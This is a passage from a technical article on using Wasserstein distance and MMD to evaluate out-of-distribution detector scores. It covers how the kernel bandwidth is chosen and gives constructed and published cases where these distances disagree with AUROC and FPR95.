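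Their main result is that the sample median of the squared distances converges to the median of this mixture. For n points in total, the error is approximately normal and shrinks as 1/√n. Its size is also inversely proportional to the density of the mixture at its median, so the median is hard to estimate if few pairs have a distance close to it. The extreme case is two well-separated samples of equal size, where the median falls in the nearly empty range between short and long distances.

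They also prove that such a range exists. In one dimension, their condition is that the squared gap between the means is at least λ times the sum of the two variances, for some λ above 75. Then, with probability at least 1 − 75/λ, the squared distance between points from different samples exceeds the squared distance between points within either sample by at least 1/25 of the squared gap. If both standard deviations are 1, the condition requires a gap of more than about 12. Since α² + (1 − α)² is at least 2α(1 − α), they conclude that distances within the samples determine the median when the samples are well separated and of unequal size. This agrees with the last three rows of the table above. When the samples are of equal size, the large-sample theory does not settle whether the median is a distance within or between samples. In a finite sample, that depends on the number of pairs of each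 kind.

Garreau and colleagues then tested the rule on single numbers, which makes their experiments more relevant to detector scores than most work on kernels. They compared the median bandwidth with the one that gives a test the most power, meaning the best chance of detecting a real difference. In the first experiment, the two distributions were normal with variance 1 and different means. When the means were far apart and the test used the estimate based on all pairs, the median bandwidth was almost identical to the most powerful one. They had no theoretical explanation for this match and called it a remarkable coincidence.

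In the second experiment, only the variances differed, and the median rule now gave a bandwidth that was too wide. The loss, measured by how quickly a test's p-value shrinks as the sample grows, was moderate. For small changes in variance, the median bandwidth did about as well as the best one.

The median rule is a reasonable choice for testing whether one set of scores lies higher than another. But the bandwidth that gives the most powerful test may not make MMD² a useful measure of distance. For large shifts of the mean, the median rule is close to the best choice for testing, yet MMD² computed with it can fall as the shift grows.

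### Differences finer than the overall spread

The median rule fails when the two distributions differ on a much smaller scale than their overall spread. Gretton, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, in *Optimal kernel choice for large-scale two-sample tests*, warn that the rule is not guaranteed to be optimal. In their example, one sample forms a five-by-five grid of round blobs in a plane, and the other forms a grid of stretched blobs. Most pairs of points lie in different blobs, so the median distance reflects the size of the grid, but the samples differ in the shape of each blob.

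Sutherland and colleagues repeated this experiment with 500 points per sample and 30 candidate bandwidths. The median rule gave too wide a kernel in all 100 repetitions. They also tested the rule on real and generated images of handwritten digits, where the median bandwidth was five times as wide as the one chosen for power. The test distinguished the real images from the generated ones in 42% of repetitions with the median bandwidth and in 57% with the bandwidth chosen for power.

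Detector scores can have the same structure if their level depends strongly on the kind of image. Suppose that a third of the ID scores lie around 0, a third around 100 and a third around 200, each group with a standard deviation of 1, and that every OOD score is 2 higher than the matching ID score. The median distance between scores is about 100. With σ = 100, MMD² is about 0.0001, which is too small to distinguish from 0 with any realistic sample size. With σ = 1, it is 0.19.

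A test should detect this difference, but someone choosing a detector should also check how well it performs at individual thresholds. The AUROC is only 0.64, and the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most 23 percentage points at any threshold. The small MMD² understates the separation, but a narrow kernel also picks up differences that a single threshold can only partly exploit. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of image would be more useful than narrowing the kernel.

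### Recent evidence for narrower kernels

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the median rule often sets the bandwidth too wide. Both study vectors that neural networks compute from images, sounds or music, and neither studies detector scores.

Napolitano and Nguyen damaged 50 photographs in 20 ways, such as blurring, at ten levels of severity, and checked whether MMD² rose with the damage. For each of 78 network layers, they tried the median rule's γ and nine multiples of it. In the detailed results for one network, the best γ was usually between one and ten times the median rule's value, which means a σ between about a third of the median distance and the full median distance. Above ten times, the kernel gave high similarity only to near-duplicates, and the measure stopped working.

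In Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's experiments, the median rule missed most rotations. With σ² set to 0.05 to 0.1 times the median squared distance (σ at 0.22 to 0.32 times the median distance), the test detected 18 to 20 of the 20 rotations in each set of music and audio vectors, and it still detected every shift of the mean. For image vectors, the best Gaussian bandwidth detected only 26 of 50 rotations, but the median rule detected every rotation once there were at least 10,000 images in each sample.

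A narrow kernel isn't always better. In a comparison of real generative models with their training data, the median rule detected a difference in one pair that the narrow bandwidth missed. The factor of about a quarter also probably doesn't transfer to detector scores, because points in hundreds of dimensions tend to be at similar distances from one another, whereas scores on a line include many close pairs. For normally distributed scores, 16% of pairs are closer than 0.3 times the median distance. The choice of distance between image vectors mattered too. A kernel based on the sum of absolute coordinate differences caught all 20 rotations, while the best Gaussian kernel caught about half. Single scores don't involve this choice, because the sum is just |x − y|.

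Most other results on high-dimensional data have even less bearing on detector scores, which have only one dimension. For example, Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, cite work showing that the median distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions and that kernels wider than that distance often have more power.

### Choosing the bandwidth for a test

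If the aim is to decide whether two samples differ at all, the bandwidth can be chosen for the power it gives the test. An early method was to try several bandwidths and keep the one with the largest MMD. Gretton, Sriperumbudur and colleagues reported that this reliably beat the median rule in experiments, but the method ignores sampling noise. In the blobs experiment, Sutherland and colleagues found that it often selected bandwidths with a large but very noisy MMD² and therefore little power.

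Both papers instead maximise a ratio:

MMD² / (standard deviation of its estimate)

When the ratio is large, the estimate will usually exceed the test's threshold. For large samples, maximising the ratio also maximises the test's power. Gretton, Sriperumbudur and colleagues derived this result for the fast, noisy estimate of MMD², and Sutherland and colleagues derived it for the estimate that uses all pairs. In the blobs experiment, the bandwidths chosen this way were close to the best available.

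Choosing the bandwidth σ and running the test on the same scores produces too many false positives, because the kernel has been picked to make those particular scores look different. The usual procedure is to split both samples, choose σ on one part and run the test on the other. This leaves fewer scores for the test, so with small samples the test can lose more power from the split than it gains from the better kernel.

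MMDAgg, a method from Schrab and colleagues, avoids the split. It runs a test for each of many bandwidths on all the data and reports a difference if any test detects one. Running many tests would normally raise the false-positive rate, so MMDAgg makes each test stricter until the whole procedure has the intended rate. Schrab and colleagues prove that this works for samples of any size, and they combined up to 12,000 kernels without losing power. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that the standard version detected at least 90% of the rotations in each of their five sets of vectors. Its false-positive rate was 5%, as intended, and it took about 16 times as long as a test with one kernel.

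None of these methods produces a number suitable for ranking detectors. MMDAgg only tests whether the two samples differ. Choosing the bandwidth for power does yield an MMD², but each detector gets its own kernel, and the kernel that makes a difference easiest to detect isn't the one that best reflects its size. With thousands of scores per sample, these tests also find a difference for almost any working detector.

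### Bandwidths that allow detectors to be compared

For a fair comparison, the kernel must not depend on the OOD scores, the sample sizes or the unit of the scores. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide all scores by the standard deviation of held-out ID scores, as in the default recipe for preparing scores, and use the same σ for every detector and every OOD dataset. With σ = 1, two scores count as similar if they differ by less than about one ID standard deviation.

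Averaging over several bandwidths makes MMD² level off at a larger gap between the samples than it does with a single fixed σ. The average of several Gaussian kernels is a valid kernel, and its MMD² is the average of their individual MMD² values. The next table uses the same normal scores as the table of gaps above, and the average is taken over bandwidths of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 ID standard deviations.

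| Gap between the means | MMD², σ = 1 | MMD², average of five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.15 | 1.46 |

Neither column falls as the gap widens, and the average still differs between gaps of 4, 10 and 20. The average is less sensitive than the σ = 1 kernel to gaps below 2, because the widest kernels contribute little at those gaps.

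Combined kernels are already common. Sutherland and colleagues trained image generators using a sum of six Gaussian kernels with fixed bandwidths from 2 to 80. The M3-Score, a recent measure from Nishankar and colleagues, also uses several bandwidths. Researchers should state whether they add or average the kernels, because MMD² can reach 12 with a sum of six Gaussian kernels but only 2 with their average.

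The largest MMD² over a fixed list of bandwidths can also be used to compare detectors, provided the list is in ID standard deviations and is the same for all of them. For the normal scores above and a fine enough list, this maximum is 1.24 at a gap of 4 and 1.80 at a gap of 10. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, which matters most for small samples and weak detectors.

The median distance between held-out ID scores can replace the ID standard deviation as the unit of bandwidth. It is less sensitive to extreme scores and equals about 0.95 standard deviations for normal scores, but it fails when most ID scores are tied. With either unit, different detectors can still have ID score distributions of different shapes, and no bandwidth removes that difference.

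Pooled rules are harder to defend because, even with squared distances, they use a different kernel for each pair of samples. A published MMD² based on a pooled median can still be informative when the separation is modest and the sample sizes are equal, as the first two rows of the table of gaps suggest. For very good detectors or unequal sample sizes, a difference between two such values may be due only to the bandwidth rule.

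The five separate values are also worth printing next to their average. If one detector has the larger MMD² at every bandwidth, the choice of σ can't explain its lead. If the order changes with σ, as it did for the three normal distributions in the previous section, the detectors separate the samples in different ways. For example, one may shift all OOD scores a little, while the other shifts a few of them a lot. In that case, AUROC and FPR95 are the better guide to which detector to use.

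## Cases where the distances and detection quality disagree

A large W1 or MMD means that the ID and OOD scores have different distributions. It does not guarantee good detection, because a detector catches only the OOD inputs that score above its threshold. Constructed examples show how much the distances and detection quality can disagree. Their distributions are known, so every measure can be computed exactly, without sampling error.

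Throughout the table below, the ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and MMD² uses σ = 1. A threshold of 1.645 accepts 95% of ID inputs, so FPR95 is the share of OOD scores at or below 1.645.

| OOD scores | W1 | MMD² | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: normal, mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 1.00 | 0.177 | 0.760 | 0.74 |
| Reversed shift: normal, mean −1, standard deviation 1 | 1.00 | 0.177 | 0.240 | 0.996 |
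| Wider spread: normal, mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 1.60 | 0.204 | 0.500 | 0.71 |
| Rare extremes: 95% like the ID scores, 5% near 100 | 5.00 | 0.003 | 0.525 | 0.90 |

W1 is largest for the detector with rare extremes, MMD² for the one with the wider spread, and AUROC for the one with the plain shift. None of the four detectors is good, since each accepts at least 70% of OOD inputs at the 95% threshold.

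The measures agree best for a plain shift. The two histograms have the same shape and overlap heavily, and F and G run side by side without crossing. The only likely mistake is to take a W1 of one ID standard deviation as a sign of good detection, a mistake that checking FPR95 would prevent. For the detector to let through just 5% of OOD inputs, the OOD mean would have to be 2 × 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations above the ID mean, which gives an AUROC of 0.990.

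### Scores that point the wrong way

Neither distance depends on direction, so the reversed shift has the same W1 and MMD² as the plain shift. Its histograms are a mirror image of the plain shift's, and a reader who doesn't check the colours could easily miss the reversal. It is obvious from the ROC curve, which runs below the diagonal, and from the difference between the means, Δ, which is −1.

Reversing the sign of the score changes the AUROC from 0.240 to 0.760 and the FPR95 from 0.996 to 0.74, so the distances correctly indicated that the score contains useful information. *Bag of Coins* (2025) makes this correction for a p-value score. A low p-value marks an input as OOD, the raw AUROC is below 0.5, and the paper reports one minus the raw AUROC.

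The correction works only if the same sign suits every source of OOD inputs. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, studied a score that doesn't meet this condition. The score is used to tell AI-generated images from real photographs, which correspond to ID inputs. It measures how much a neural network's representation of an image changes when random noise is added to the image, on the assumption that the representation changes more for generated images. At a noise level of 0.05, the AUROC was 0.931 for images from the generator BigGAN and 0.408 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Reversing the sign would raise the second figure to 0.592 but lower the first to 0.069.

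A wrong sign in the code can't explain this, because it would have reversed the results for all seven generators tested. The direction also depended on the noise level. At 0.01, all seven AUROCs were above 0.5, and at 0.3, six of the seven were below it. Comparing the mean score of the photographs with that of each generator's images correctly predicted whether the AUROC was above or below 0.5 in all 21 combinations of generator and noise level. Printing Δ next to W1 would therefore have revealed every reversal.

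*Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) tests eight scores on skin-lesion images, with ID images from ISIC 2018 and OOD images from PAD-UFES-20, which contains smartphone photographs. All eight scores are computed from the same internal features of a network. Five use distances between features, such as the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, and the other three include the energy. Averaged over 13 trained networks, the AUROCs ranged from 0.387 to 0.447. These values are below 0.5, which means the scores tended to rank OOD images as more in-distribution than ID images. The FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score was about 0.98, compared with 0.95 for a score with no information.

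The OOD images had the lower median Mahalanobis score in all 13 networks. In one group of five, the median squared distance was about 13.5 for the ID images and 8.6 for the OOD images. A W1 computed from such scores would reflect the size of this gap but not that it is in the wrong direction. If both sets of scores were normal with equal spread, detectors with AUROCs of 0.402 and 0.598 would both have a W1 of about 0.35 standard deviations.

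Reversing the sign would help only a little, raising the eight AUROCs to between 0.55 and 0.61. Tran also trained three ordinary classifiers on the same features to distinguish the two datasets, and they reached 0.72 to 0.81, so the features held more information than any of the eight scores extracted. But these classifiers learned from labelled images of both datasets, which nobody has for an unknown OOD source.

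The reversed sign probably wouldn't carry over to other networks either. On a conventional network, the five distance-based scores had an average AUROC of 0.828 with their usual sign, and reversing it would give 0.172. That comparison uses only one conventional network, which has a different design from the 13 others. Those 13 had also been trained specifically to make the two datasets hard to tell apart, so the study doesn't show that these scores fail on skin images in general. The energy was a partial exception, but its AUROC of 0.506 in the three networks with the strongest version of an extra training penalty was still no better than chance.

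### Scores that differ only in spread

In the wider-spread example, the OOD histogram is a low, broad hump centred on the tall, narrow ID hump. An OOD score is as likely to be below an ID score as above it, so the AUROC is 0.5. F and G cross at 0, and the ROC curve crosses the diagonal at its midpoint. Comparing W1 with Δ again reveals the crossing. W1 is 1.60 and Δ is 0, so half the area between the curves lies on the wrong side.

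AUROC understates this detector's performance, though. At the 95% threshold the detector catches 29% of OOD inputs, slightly more than the 26% for the plain shift. AUROC weights all false-alarm rates equally, including those above one half, where the wider spread does badly and nobody would operate a detector.

A two-sided rule, which flags both unusually high and unusually low scores, separates the samples better. Flagging every score more than 1.96 from 0 accepts 95% of ID inputs and catches 51% of OOD inputs. The AUROC of the absolute score |s| is (2/π) · arctan 3, or 0.795. The detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most 24 percentage points with one threshold and by at most 48 with two. The large W1 and MMD² therefore reflected a difference that is useful for detection, but the one-sided rule used only part of it.

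But the rule has to be chosen before anyone has seen the OOD inputs. If their scores were more tightly clustered than the ID scores, with a standard deviation of 1/3, the AUROC of |s| would be 0.205, even though W1 would still be 0.53. The two-sided rule also does worse for the plain shift, where the OOD scores simply move up, letting through 83% of OOD inputs instead of 74%. A two-sided rule therefore needs a reason based on how the score works, because a large distance on one OOD dataset isn't enough to justify it.

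### A few extreme scores

W1 is 5 in the rare-extremes example because 5% of the weight moves a distance of 100. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) gives the general formula. If a share ε of a distribution moves a distance L, the Wasserstein distance is εL, which grows without limit as L increases. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2021) attributes this sensitivity to the requirement that a transport plan match both distributions completely. The plan can't leave out the small amount of weight that has to move very far.

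The same 5% hardly affects MMD. The other 95% of OOD scores match the ID scores and cancel, so MMD is 0.05 times the MMD between the ID scores and the extreme ones. MMD² is then 0.0025 × 1.155, or about 0.003. *Closed-form Expressions for Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Applications to Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (2019) shows that, for any kernel that falls to zero with distance, moving one point of a sample very far away barely changes MMD². The paper treats this as a defect because it uses MMD to train a network whose internal codes should stay near the origin, and the penalty for a few distant codes is too small to bring them back.

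Tests on real data can miss such changes too. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski displaced 2% of the points in a set of music vectors, none of their tests detected the change in more than 2 of 20 runs. With the intended false-positive rate of 5%, a test would give about one detection in 20 runs by chance.

In a plot of the full range, the extreme scores form a tiny bar far to the right, and all the other scores fall in a single column near 0. If the plot stops at a score of 5, the two histograms look identical apart from a 5% difference in height. The plot of F and G is clearer because G is 0.05 below F from about 3 to 100, and the long, thin area between them accounts for nearly all of W1. Comparing the medians, which differ by only 0.07, is a quick numerical check.

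Δ cannot replace AUROC when some scores are extreme. If the other 95% of OOD scores had a mean of −1 instead of 0, Δ would be 4.05, which suggests that the detector has the right direction, but the AUROC would be 0.278.

Several researchers have proposed distances that limit the effect of outliers. *A New Robust Partial p-Wasserstein-Based Metric for Comparing Distributions* (2024) presents a distance that rises by at most δ when outliers make up a share δ of the data, provided that no two points are more than 1 apart. *Magnitude Distance* (2026) compares 500 points from a clean distribution with 500 from a contaminated one. As the outliers move further out, the Wasserstein distance keeps growing, while the paper's measure levels off.

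These methods treat outliers as noise, but an extreme OOD score may be a correct detection. If 5% of the OOD images are completely black and score near 100, the detector catches them by a large margin. But a W1 of 5 doesn't show how well it detects the other 95%.

### How the two distances complement each other

In the next table, the share of OOD scores that move and the distance they move vary. The moved scores keep a standard deviation of 1, and the rest match the ID scores.

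| Share of OOD scores moved | New mean of the moved scores | W1 | MMD² | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.525 |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 0.003 | 0.525 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 1.14 | 1.000 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 1.15 | 1.000 |

W1 is the share of scores that moved multiplied by the distance they moved, so a nearly useless detector and a nearly perfect one can both have a W1 of 5. MMD² differs between these two detectors because, once the moved scores are several bandwidths away, MMD depends almost entirely on how many moved. For the same reason, shifts of 5 and 100 can both give an MMD² of about 1.15, although their W1 values differ.

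In this family of examples, MMD² and W1 together determine what share of the scores moved and how far. For the rare extremes, the share is √(0.00289/1.155) = 0.05, and the distance is 5/0.05 = 100. Real scores rarely divide so neatly into those that moved and those that didn't. An MMD² of 0.003 could also come from moving every OOD score up by 0.12, but W1 would then be 0.12. A large W1 with a very small MMD² therefore suggests a few distant scores, provided that the bandwidth isn't far too narrow or too wide for the rest.

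### Good order in a narrow range

A detector can also rank inputs almost perfectly when the distances between its ID and OOD scores are small. Suppose the ID scores have mean 0, the OOD scores have mean 0.04, and both have standard deviation 0.01. The AUROC is 0.998 and FPR95 is 0.009, so fewer than 1% of OOD inputs are accepted at the 95% threshold. But W1 is 0.04 and MMD² with σ = 1 is 0.0016, both lower than for any of the four weak detectors in the first table.

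On an axis from −1 to 1, the two histograms look like a single spike, and the two separate humps are visible only when zoomed in. Dividing the scores by the ID standard deviation, as in the default recipe, raises W1 to 4 and MMD² to 1.07.

The same effect appears in real scores from the image detector that Zhou and Wang tested. These scores are cosine similarities, so they can't exceed 1. At a noise level of 0.01, the mean similarity was 0.9952 for photographs and 0.9615 for images from the generator GLIDE. W1 is at least the difference between these means, about 0.034. It is at most about 0.043, because moving the photographs' scores up to 1 and then down to the GLIDE images' scores covers an average distance of 0.0048 + 0.0385. Despite this small distance, the AUROC was 0.973.

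At a noise level of 0.3, the mean similarity was 0.389 for photographs and 0.650 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so W1 was at least 0.261. The AUROC was 0.149. The unscaled W1 was therefore at least six times as large for the combination with by far the worse AUROC. This happened because the higher noise level both spreads the similarities over a wider range and reverses which group has the higher similarities.

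### The tail where the threshold sits

A detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs has its threshold in the upper tail of the ID scores. Neither distance gives this tail extra weight. W1 integrates the absolute difference between the two samples' cumulative distribution functions, with equal weight everywhere on the score axis, and MMD² depends mostly on the regions that contain many scores.

Suppose the OOD scores are normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Most ID scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but a few have mean 10, perhaps because they come from blurred photographs.

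| Share of ID scores near 10 | W1 | MMD² | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.83 | 1.09 | 0.960 | 0.004 |
| 6% | 4.76 | 1.07 | 0.940 | 1.00 |

When 4% of ID scores are near 10, the detector can reject all of them and still accept 95% of ID inputs, so the threshold is 2.31 and the detector accepts almost no OOD inputs. When 6% are near 10, the detector has to accept some of them to reach 95%. This raises the threshold to 9.03, and the detector then accepts almost every OOD input.

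Neither distance can reflect this jump. Moving 2% of the ID scores by 10 changes W1 by at most 0.2. Moving them by any amount changes MMD by at most 0.02 × √2 ≈ 0.028. AUROC barely changes either, so computing it alongside the distances wouldn't reveal the problem.

FPR95 exaggerates the difference between these two detectors, because they perform similarly at nearby thresholds. When they accept 90% of ID inputs, both accept fewer than one OOD input in a thousand. A reader can detect this problem by comparing the share of OOD inputs accepted at several ID acceptance rates, such as 90%, 95% and 99%, or by plotting the ROC curve near the intended threshold. In a histogram, a small group of ID scores beyond the OOD hump is a sign that FPR95 may be misleading.

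The choice of threshold caused a similar problem in the lunar-lander benchmark of Mittag and colleagues. For a fault that exaggerates every movement, a detector that compares the lander's movement with the predictions of several neural networks had the best AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.927. But its alarm threshold was the highest score seen on held-out normal flights, and it took an average of 297 time steps, out of a possible 334, to sound the alarm. A detector with an AUROC of 0.899 and a different threshold rule took 27. With the first detector, faulty flights usually scored higher than normal ones but stayed below the threshold until late in the flight.

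### Does a wider gap help once AUROC is 1?

W1 keeps growing as the gap between the two samples' scores widens, even after AUROC has reached 1. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that a wider gap is useful in practice because it leaves more workable thresholds. Their separation measure, AUTC, has since appeared in work on other applications, including arc welding (*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, 2025).

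The argument is sound in principle, but the benefit depends on where the threshold is. If ID scores have mean 0 and OOD scores have mean 5 or 10, all with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC rounds to 1.000 in both cases. If a new camera then raises every ID score by 1, the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 1.645 increases from 5% to 26% for either OOD mean.

The wider gap helps only if the threshold moves into it. At a threshold of 4, the false-alarm rate is 0.003%, and the new camera raises it to only 0.13%. This threshold lets through 16% of OOD inputs if their mean score is 5 and almost none if it is 10. A user can set this threshold from the ID scores alone, at four standard deviations above their mean, but needs OOD scores to know that few OOD inputs will get through.

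The size of the gap is hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 raises W1 from 10 to 100, but it also multiplies the drift by 10, so the detector is no more robust to it. Increasing the standard deviation of the OOD scores from 1 to 2.5 while keeping their mean at 10 leaves W1 at 10, and the AUROC still rounds to 1.000. But if the OOD scores later fall by 3, a threshold of 4 misses 12% of them, compared with 0.13% when the standard deviation is 1.

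A more direct measure of the available room is the distance from the 99th percentile of the ID scores to the 1st percentile of the OOD scores, in ID standard deviations. It is 5.3 for the narrower OOD distribution and 1.9 for the wider one. MMD² with σ = 1 is of little use here because it levels off before gaps get this wide.

Little experimental evidence shows that separation makes detectors more robust, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave the question open. They tested ODIN and SNGP with two thresholds, one that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images and a lower one chosen with CIFAR-100 as a trial OOD set. For each detector, the share of OOD images accepted changed most on the dataset with the worst AUTC. It fell from 50.9% to 17.0% for ODIN on SVHN and from 14.1% to 3.2% for SNGP on the reduced ImageNet set.

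Each detector also had its lowest AUROC on these datasets, so greater overlap between the scores would explain the result just as well. Comparing the two detectors does not support AUTC either. ODIN had an AUTC of 33.6% on the reduced ImageNet set, far worse than SNGP's 16.1% on LSUN, a set of scene photographs, but the share let through changed by about 4 percentage points in both cases. None of these tests had an AUROC of 1, where the argument for a wide gap matters most.

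Anyone who wants to rely on a wide gap can measure the drift directly by scoring ID inputs from different cameras, hospitals or months and computing W1 and Δ between those samples. If ID scores from two hospitals differ by 3 standard deviations, a gap of 5 standard deviations leaves a much smaller margin than it seems to.

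## How the distances compared with AUROC and FPR95 in published experiments

Constructed examples show how far a distance and AUROC can disagree, but not how often they disagree on real detectors. Few published experiments allow a check. The most direct is the 2021 preprint by Tonin and colleagues, which reports AUROC, FPR95, MMD and W1 for the same six scores and four OOD datasets. Two other studies, from 2017 and 2023, track individual detectors across many datasets using a different kind of distance. Newer detectors have since appeared, but the results still show how the measures relate.

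### Six scores on four datasets

Tonin and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST as the ID dataset and MNIST (handwritten digits), dSprites (simple geometric shapes), SVHN and CIFAR-10 as the OOD datasets. They reduced all images to 28 by 28 greyscale pixels.

Two of the six scores come from the paper's own model, which encodes an image as a list of features, keeps only the part that lies in a ten-dimensional subspace, and rebuilds the image from that part. The kernel-PCA score is the squared length of the part of the features outside the subspace. The full-energy score adds 100 times the error in the rebuilt image to this. The other four scores are the energy of a classifier, the reconstruction errors of PCA and of a variational autoencoder (VAE), and a score from a generative adversarial network (GAN), part of which learns to tell real images from generated ones. The published figures are averages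 over ten runs, except for PCA, which involves no randomness.

The preprint concludes that both distances tend to be higher for better detectors. The table below quantifies this tendency with Spearman rank correlations across the six scores. The correlation is 1 if the distance and the detection measure rank the scores in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For FPR95, a positive value means that larger distances go with fewer accepted OOD images.

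| OOD dataset | MMD and AUROC | W1 and AUROC | MMD and FPR95 | W1 and FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| dSprites | 0.31 | −0.26 | 0.03 | −0.49 |
| SVHN | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

With only six scores, none of these values is strong evidence on its own. Of the 720 possible orders of six items, 37 have a correlation of 0.77 or more with a given order, so a random order would reach 0.77 about 5% of the time. Still, MMD does at least as well as W1 in every row.

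On MNIST, both distances agree less well with FPR95 than with AUROC, largely because of PCA. PCA has a slightly higher AUROC than the full energy (73.2% against 69.4%) and larger distances, but at the 95% threshold it accepts 99.99% of the digits, while the full energy accepts 75.7%.

On CIFAR-10, the preprint's text doesn't match its table. According to the text, both distances are highest for the full energy, which has the best FPR95 at 0.34%. This is true of MMD, but the full energy's W1 of 1.225 is the fourth highest of the six, behind the VAE (1.539), the classifier energy (1.361) and kernel PCA (1.327). Someone choosing between the full energy and the classifier energy by W1 would pick the classifier energy, which accepts 47% of the CIFAR-10 images.

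### What went wrong on dSprites

The distances did worst on dSprites, where three of the six scores cause trouble, each for a different reason.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | MMD | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel PCA | 99.2% | 2.7% | 0.822 | 1.871 |
| VAE | 85.8% | 69.4% | 0.312 | 1.124 |
| PCA | 82.8% | 99.8% | 0.613 | 3.751 |
| Classifier energy | 63.7% | 96.2% | 0.133 | 0.989 |
| GAN | 58.0% | 73.5% | 0.369 | 1.989 |
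| Full energy | 11.6% | 99.2% | 0.461 | 1.886 |

The full energy has almost the same W1 as kernel PCA, although the full energy is the worst detector in the table and kernel PCA is the best. An AUROC of 11.6% means that a geometric shape gets a lower score than an item of clothing in about 88% of random pairs. Most of the full energy comes from the error in the rebuilt image, and a plain shape is probably easier for a network to rebuild than a shoe or a coat. Tonin and colleagues attribute the poor result to overlapping histograms, but overlap alone would bring AUROC close to 50%, not far below it. The scores are well separated but in the wrong direction, and neither distance measures direction. In 2026, Tran found milder reversals of the same kind on skin images.

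Reversing the sign of the full energy would raise its AUROC to 88.4%, the second best in the table. The correlation with AUROC would then rise from 0.31 to 0.60 for MMD but only from −0.26 to −0.14 for W1, so the sign of the full energy explains only part of W1's poor correlation with AUROC.

Much of the rest comes from PCA, which has by far the largest W1. At the 95% threshold it accepts 99.8% of the shapes, so the top 5% of clothing images must score higher than almost all of them. Yet a shape scores higher than a clothing image in 83% of random pairs. Most of the shapes' scores therefore lie above the bulk of the clothing scores but below their upper tail.

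The unit of the scores may also have inflated this W1. dSprites contains 737,280 images, far more than Fashion-MNIST. If Tonin and colleagues standardised both samples together, the dSprites scores largely determined the standard deviation, and if those scores were tightly clustered, the standard deviation would be small and W1 large. With pooled standardising, W1 can be at most 2 for samples of equal size, but it can reach 3.79 for 60,000 ID images and 737,280 OOD images.

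The GAN's AUROC on dSprites has a standard deviation of 31.9 percentage points across runs, so which sample got the higher scores probably changed from run to run. If one run has an AUROC of 90% and another 10%, the average is 50%, the same as for a useless score, but the average distance is large because the distances are large in both runs. A paper that reports distances over several runs should therefore also report how many of the runs had an AUROC below 50%.

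### Scale, squares and samples

Three details of the calculation affect how far one can trust these comparisons.

The preprint mentions standardising the scores only for its plots, so it is unclear whether the distances in its table are also based on rescaled scores. They probably are, because all the W1 values lie between 0.39 and 3.75 even though the six scores have very different formulas.

The preprint also doesn't specify whether the column headed "MMD" contains MMD or its square. Squaring doesn't change the order of the values, so the rank correlations hold either way, but the sizes of the values suggest that they are squares. PCA on SVHN has a W1 of 0.468, an AUROC close to 50% and a listed MMD of 0.042. For standardised normal scores with equal means and this W1, the preprint's bandwidth rule gives an MMD² between 0.06 and 0.10, depending on the sample sizes, and an MMD between 0.25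 and 0.31. The listed value is much closer to the MMD² range.

The distances and the AUROCs were probably computed on different ID images as well. According to the caption of the distance table, the ID sample is the 60,000 training images. But the full energy's AUPR on dSprites, with ID as the positive class, is only 0.71%. With 60,000 ID images and all 737,280 shapes, the lowest possible AUPR is 3.9%. With the 10,000 Fashion-MNIST test images instead, the lowest possible AUPR is 0.67%, which is consistent with the reported value.

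This difference favours the VAE, which gives its training images lower scores than new images of clothing, so their scores are further from the OOD scores. This may explain why the VAE has the largest MMD and W1 on MNIST (1.032 and 1.745), although kernel PCA (0.916 and 1.657) has the better AUROC and FPR95.

### One detector on several datasets

The same tables can also be used to rank the four datasets by how well a single score detects them, rather than to rank the six scores on one dataset. The next table gives the rank correlation between each distance and AUROC over the four datasets.

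| Score | MMD | W1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel PCA | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Classifier energy | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| PCA | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| VAE | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full energy | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| GAN | −0.6 | 0.0 |

For four of the six scores, MMD ranks the four datasets in the same order as AUROC. For each score, a random ranking would match the AUROC order once in 24 times. The two exceptions, the full energy and the GAN, are the only scores whose average AUROC falls below 50% on any dataset.

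Leaving these two out gives four scores and four datasets, so ranking the datasets can be compared fairly with ranking the scores. Ranking the datasets for each score gives an average correlation of 1.0 for MMD and 0.9 for W1. Ranking the scores on each dataset gives 0.65 and 0.50. So the distances were better for identifying which datasets are easy for a given detector than which detector is best on a given dataset. Sixteen results are few, and exceptions are to be expected, but there is a good reason for the pattern.

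When the detector stays the same, the unit of its scores and the distribution F of its ID scores also stay the same, and only the OOD distribution G changes. Suppose the scores of one OOD dataset are higher than the ID scores at every quantile, and those of a second OOD dataset are higher still. The second dataset then has a W1 and an AUROC at least as large as the first's, and its FPR95 is no higher. Real score distributions don't always satisfy this ordering, but those of a detector that works often come close.

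This guarantee does not hold between detectors, whose scores differ in unit and scale. If one detector's ID scores have a long upper tail and another's form a tight cluster, the two detectors can have the same W1 but very different error rates, even after their scores are standardised.

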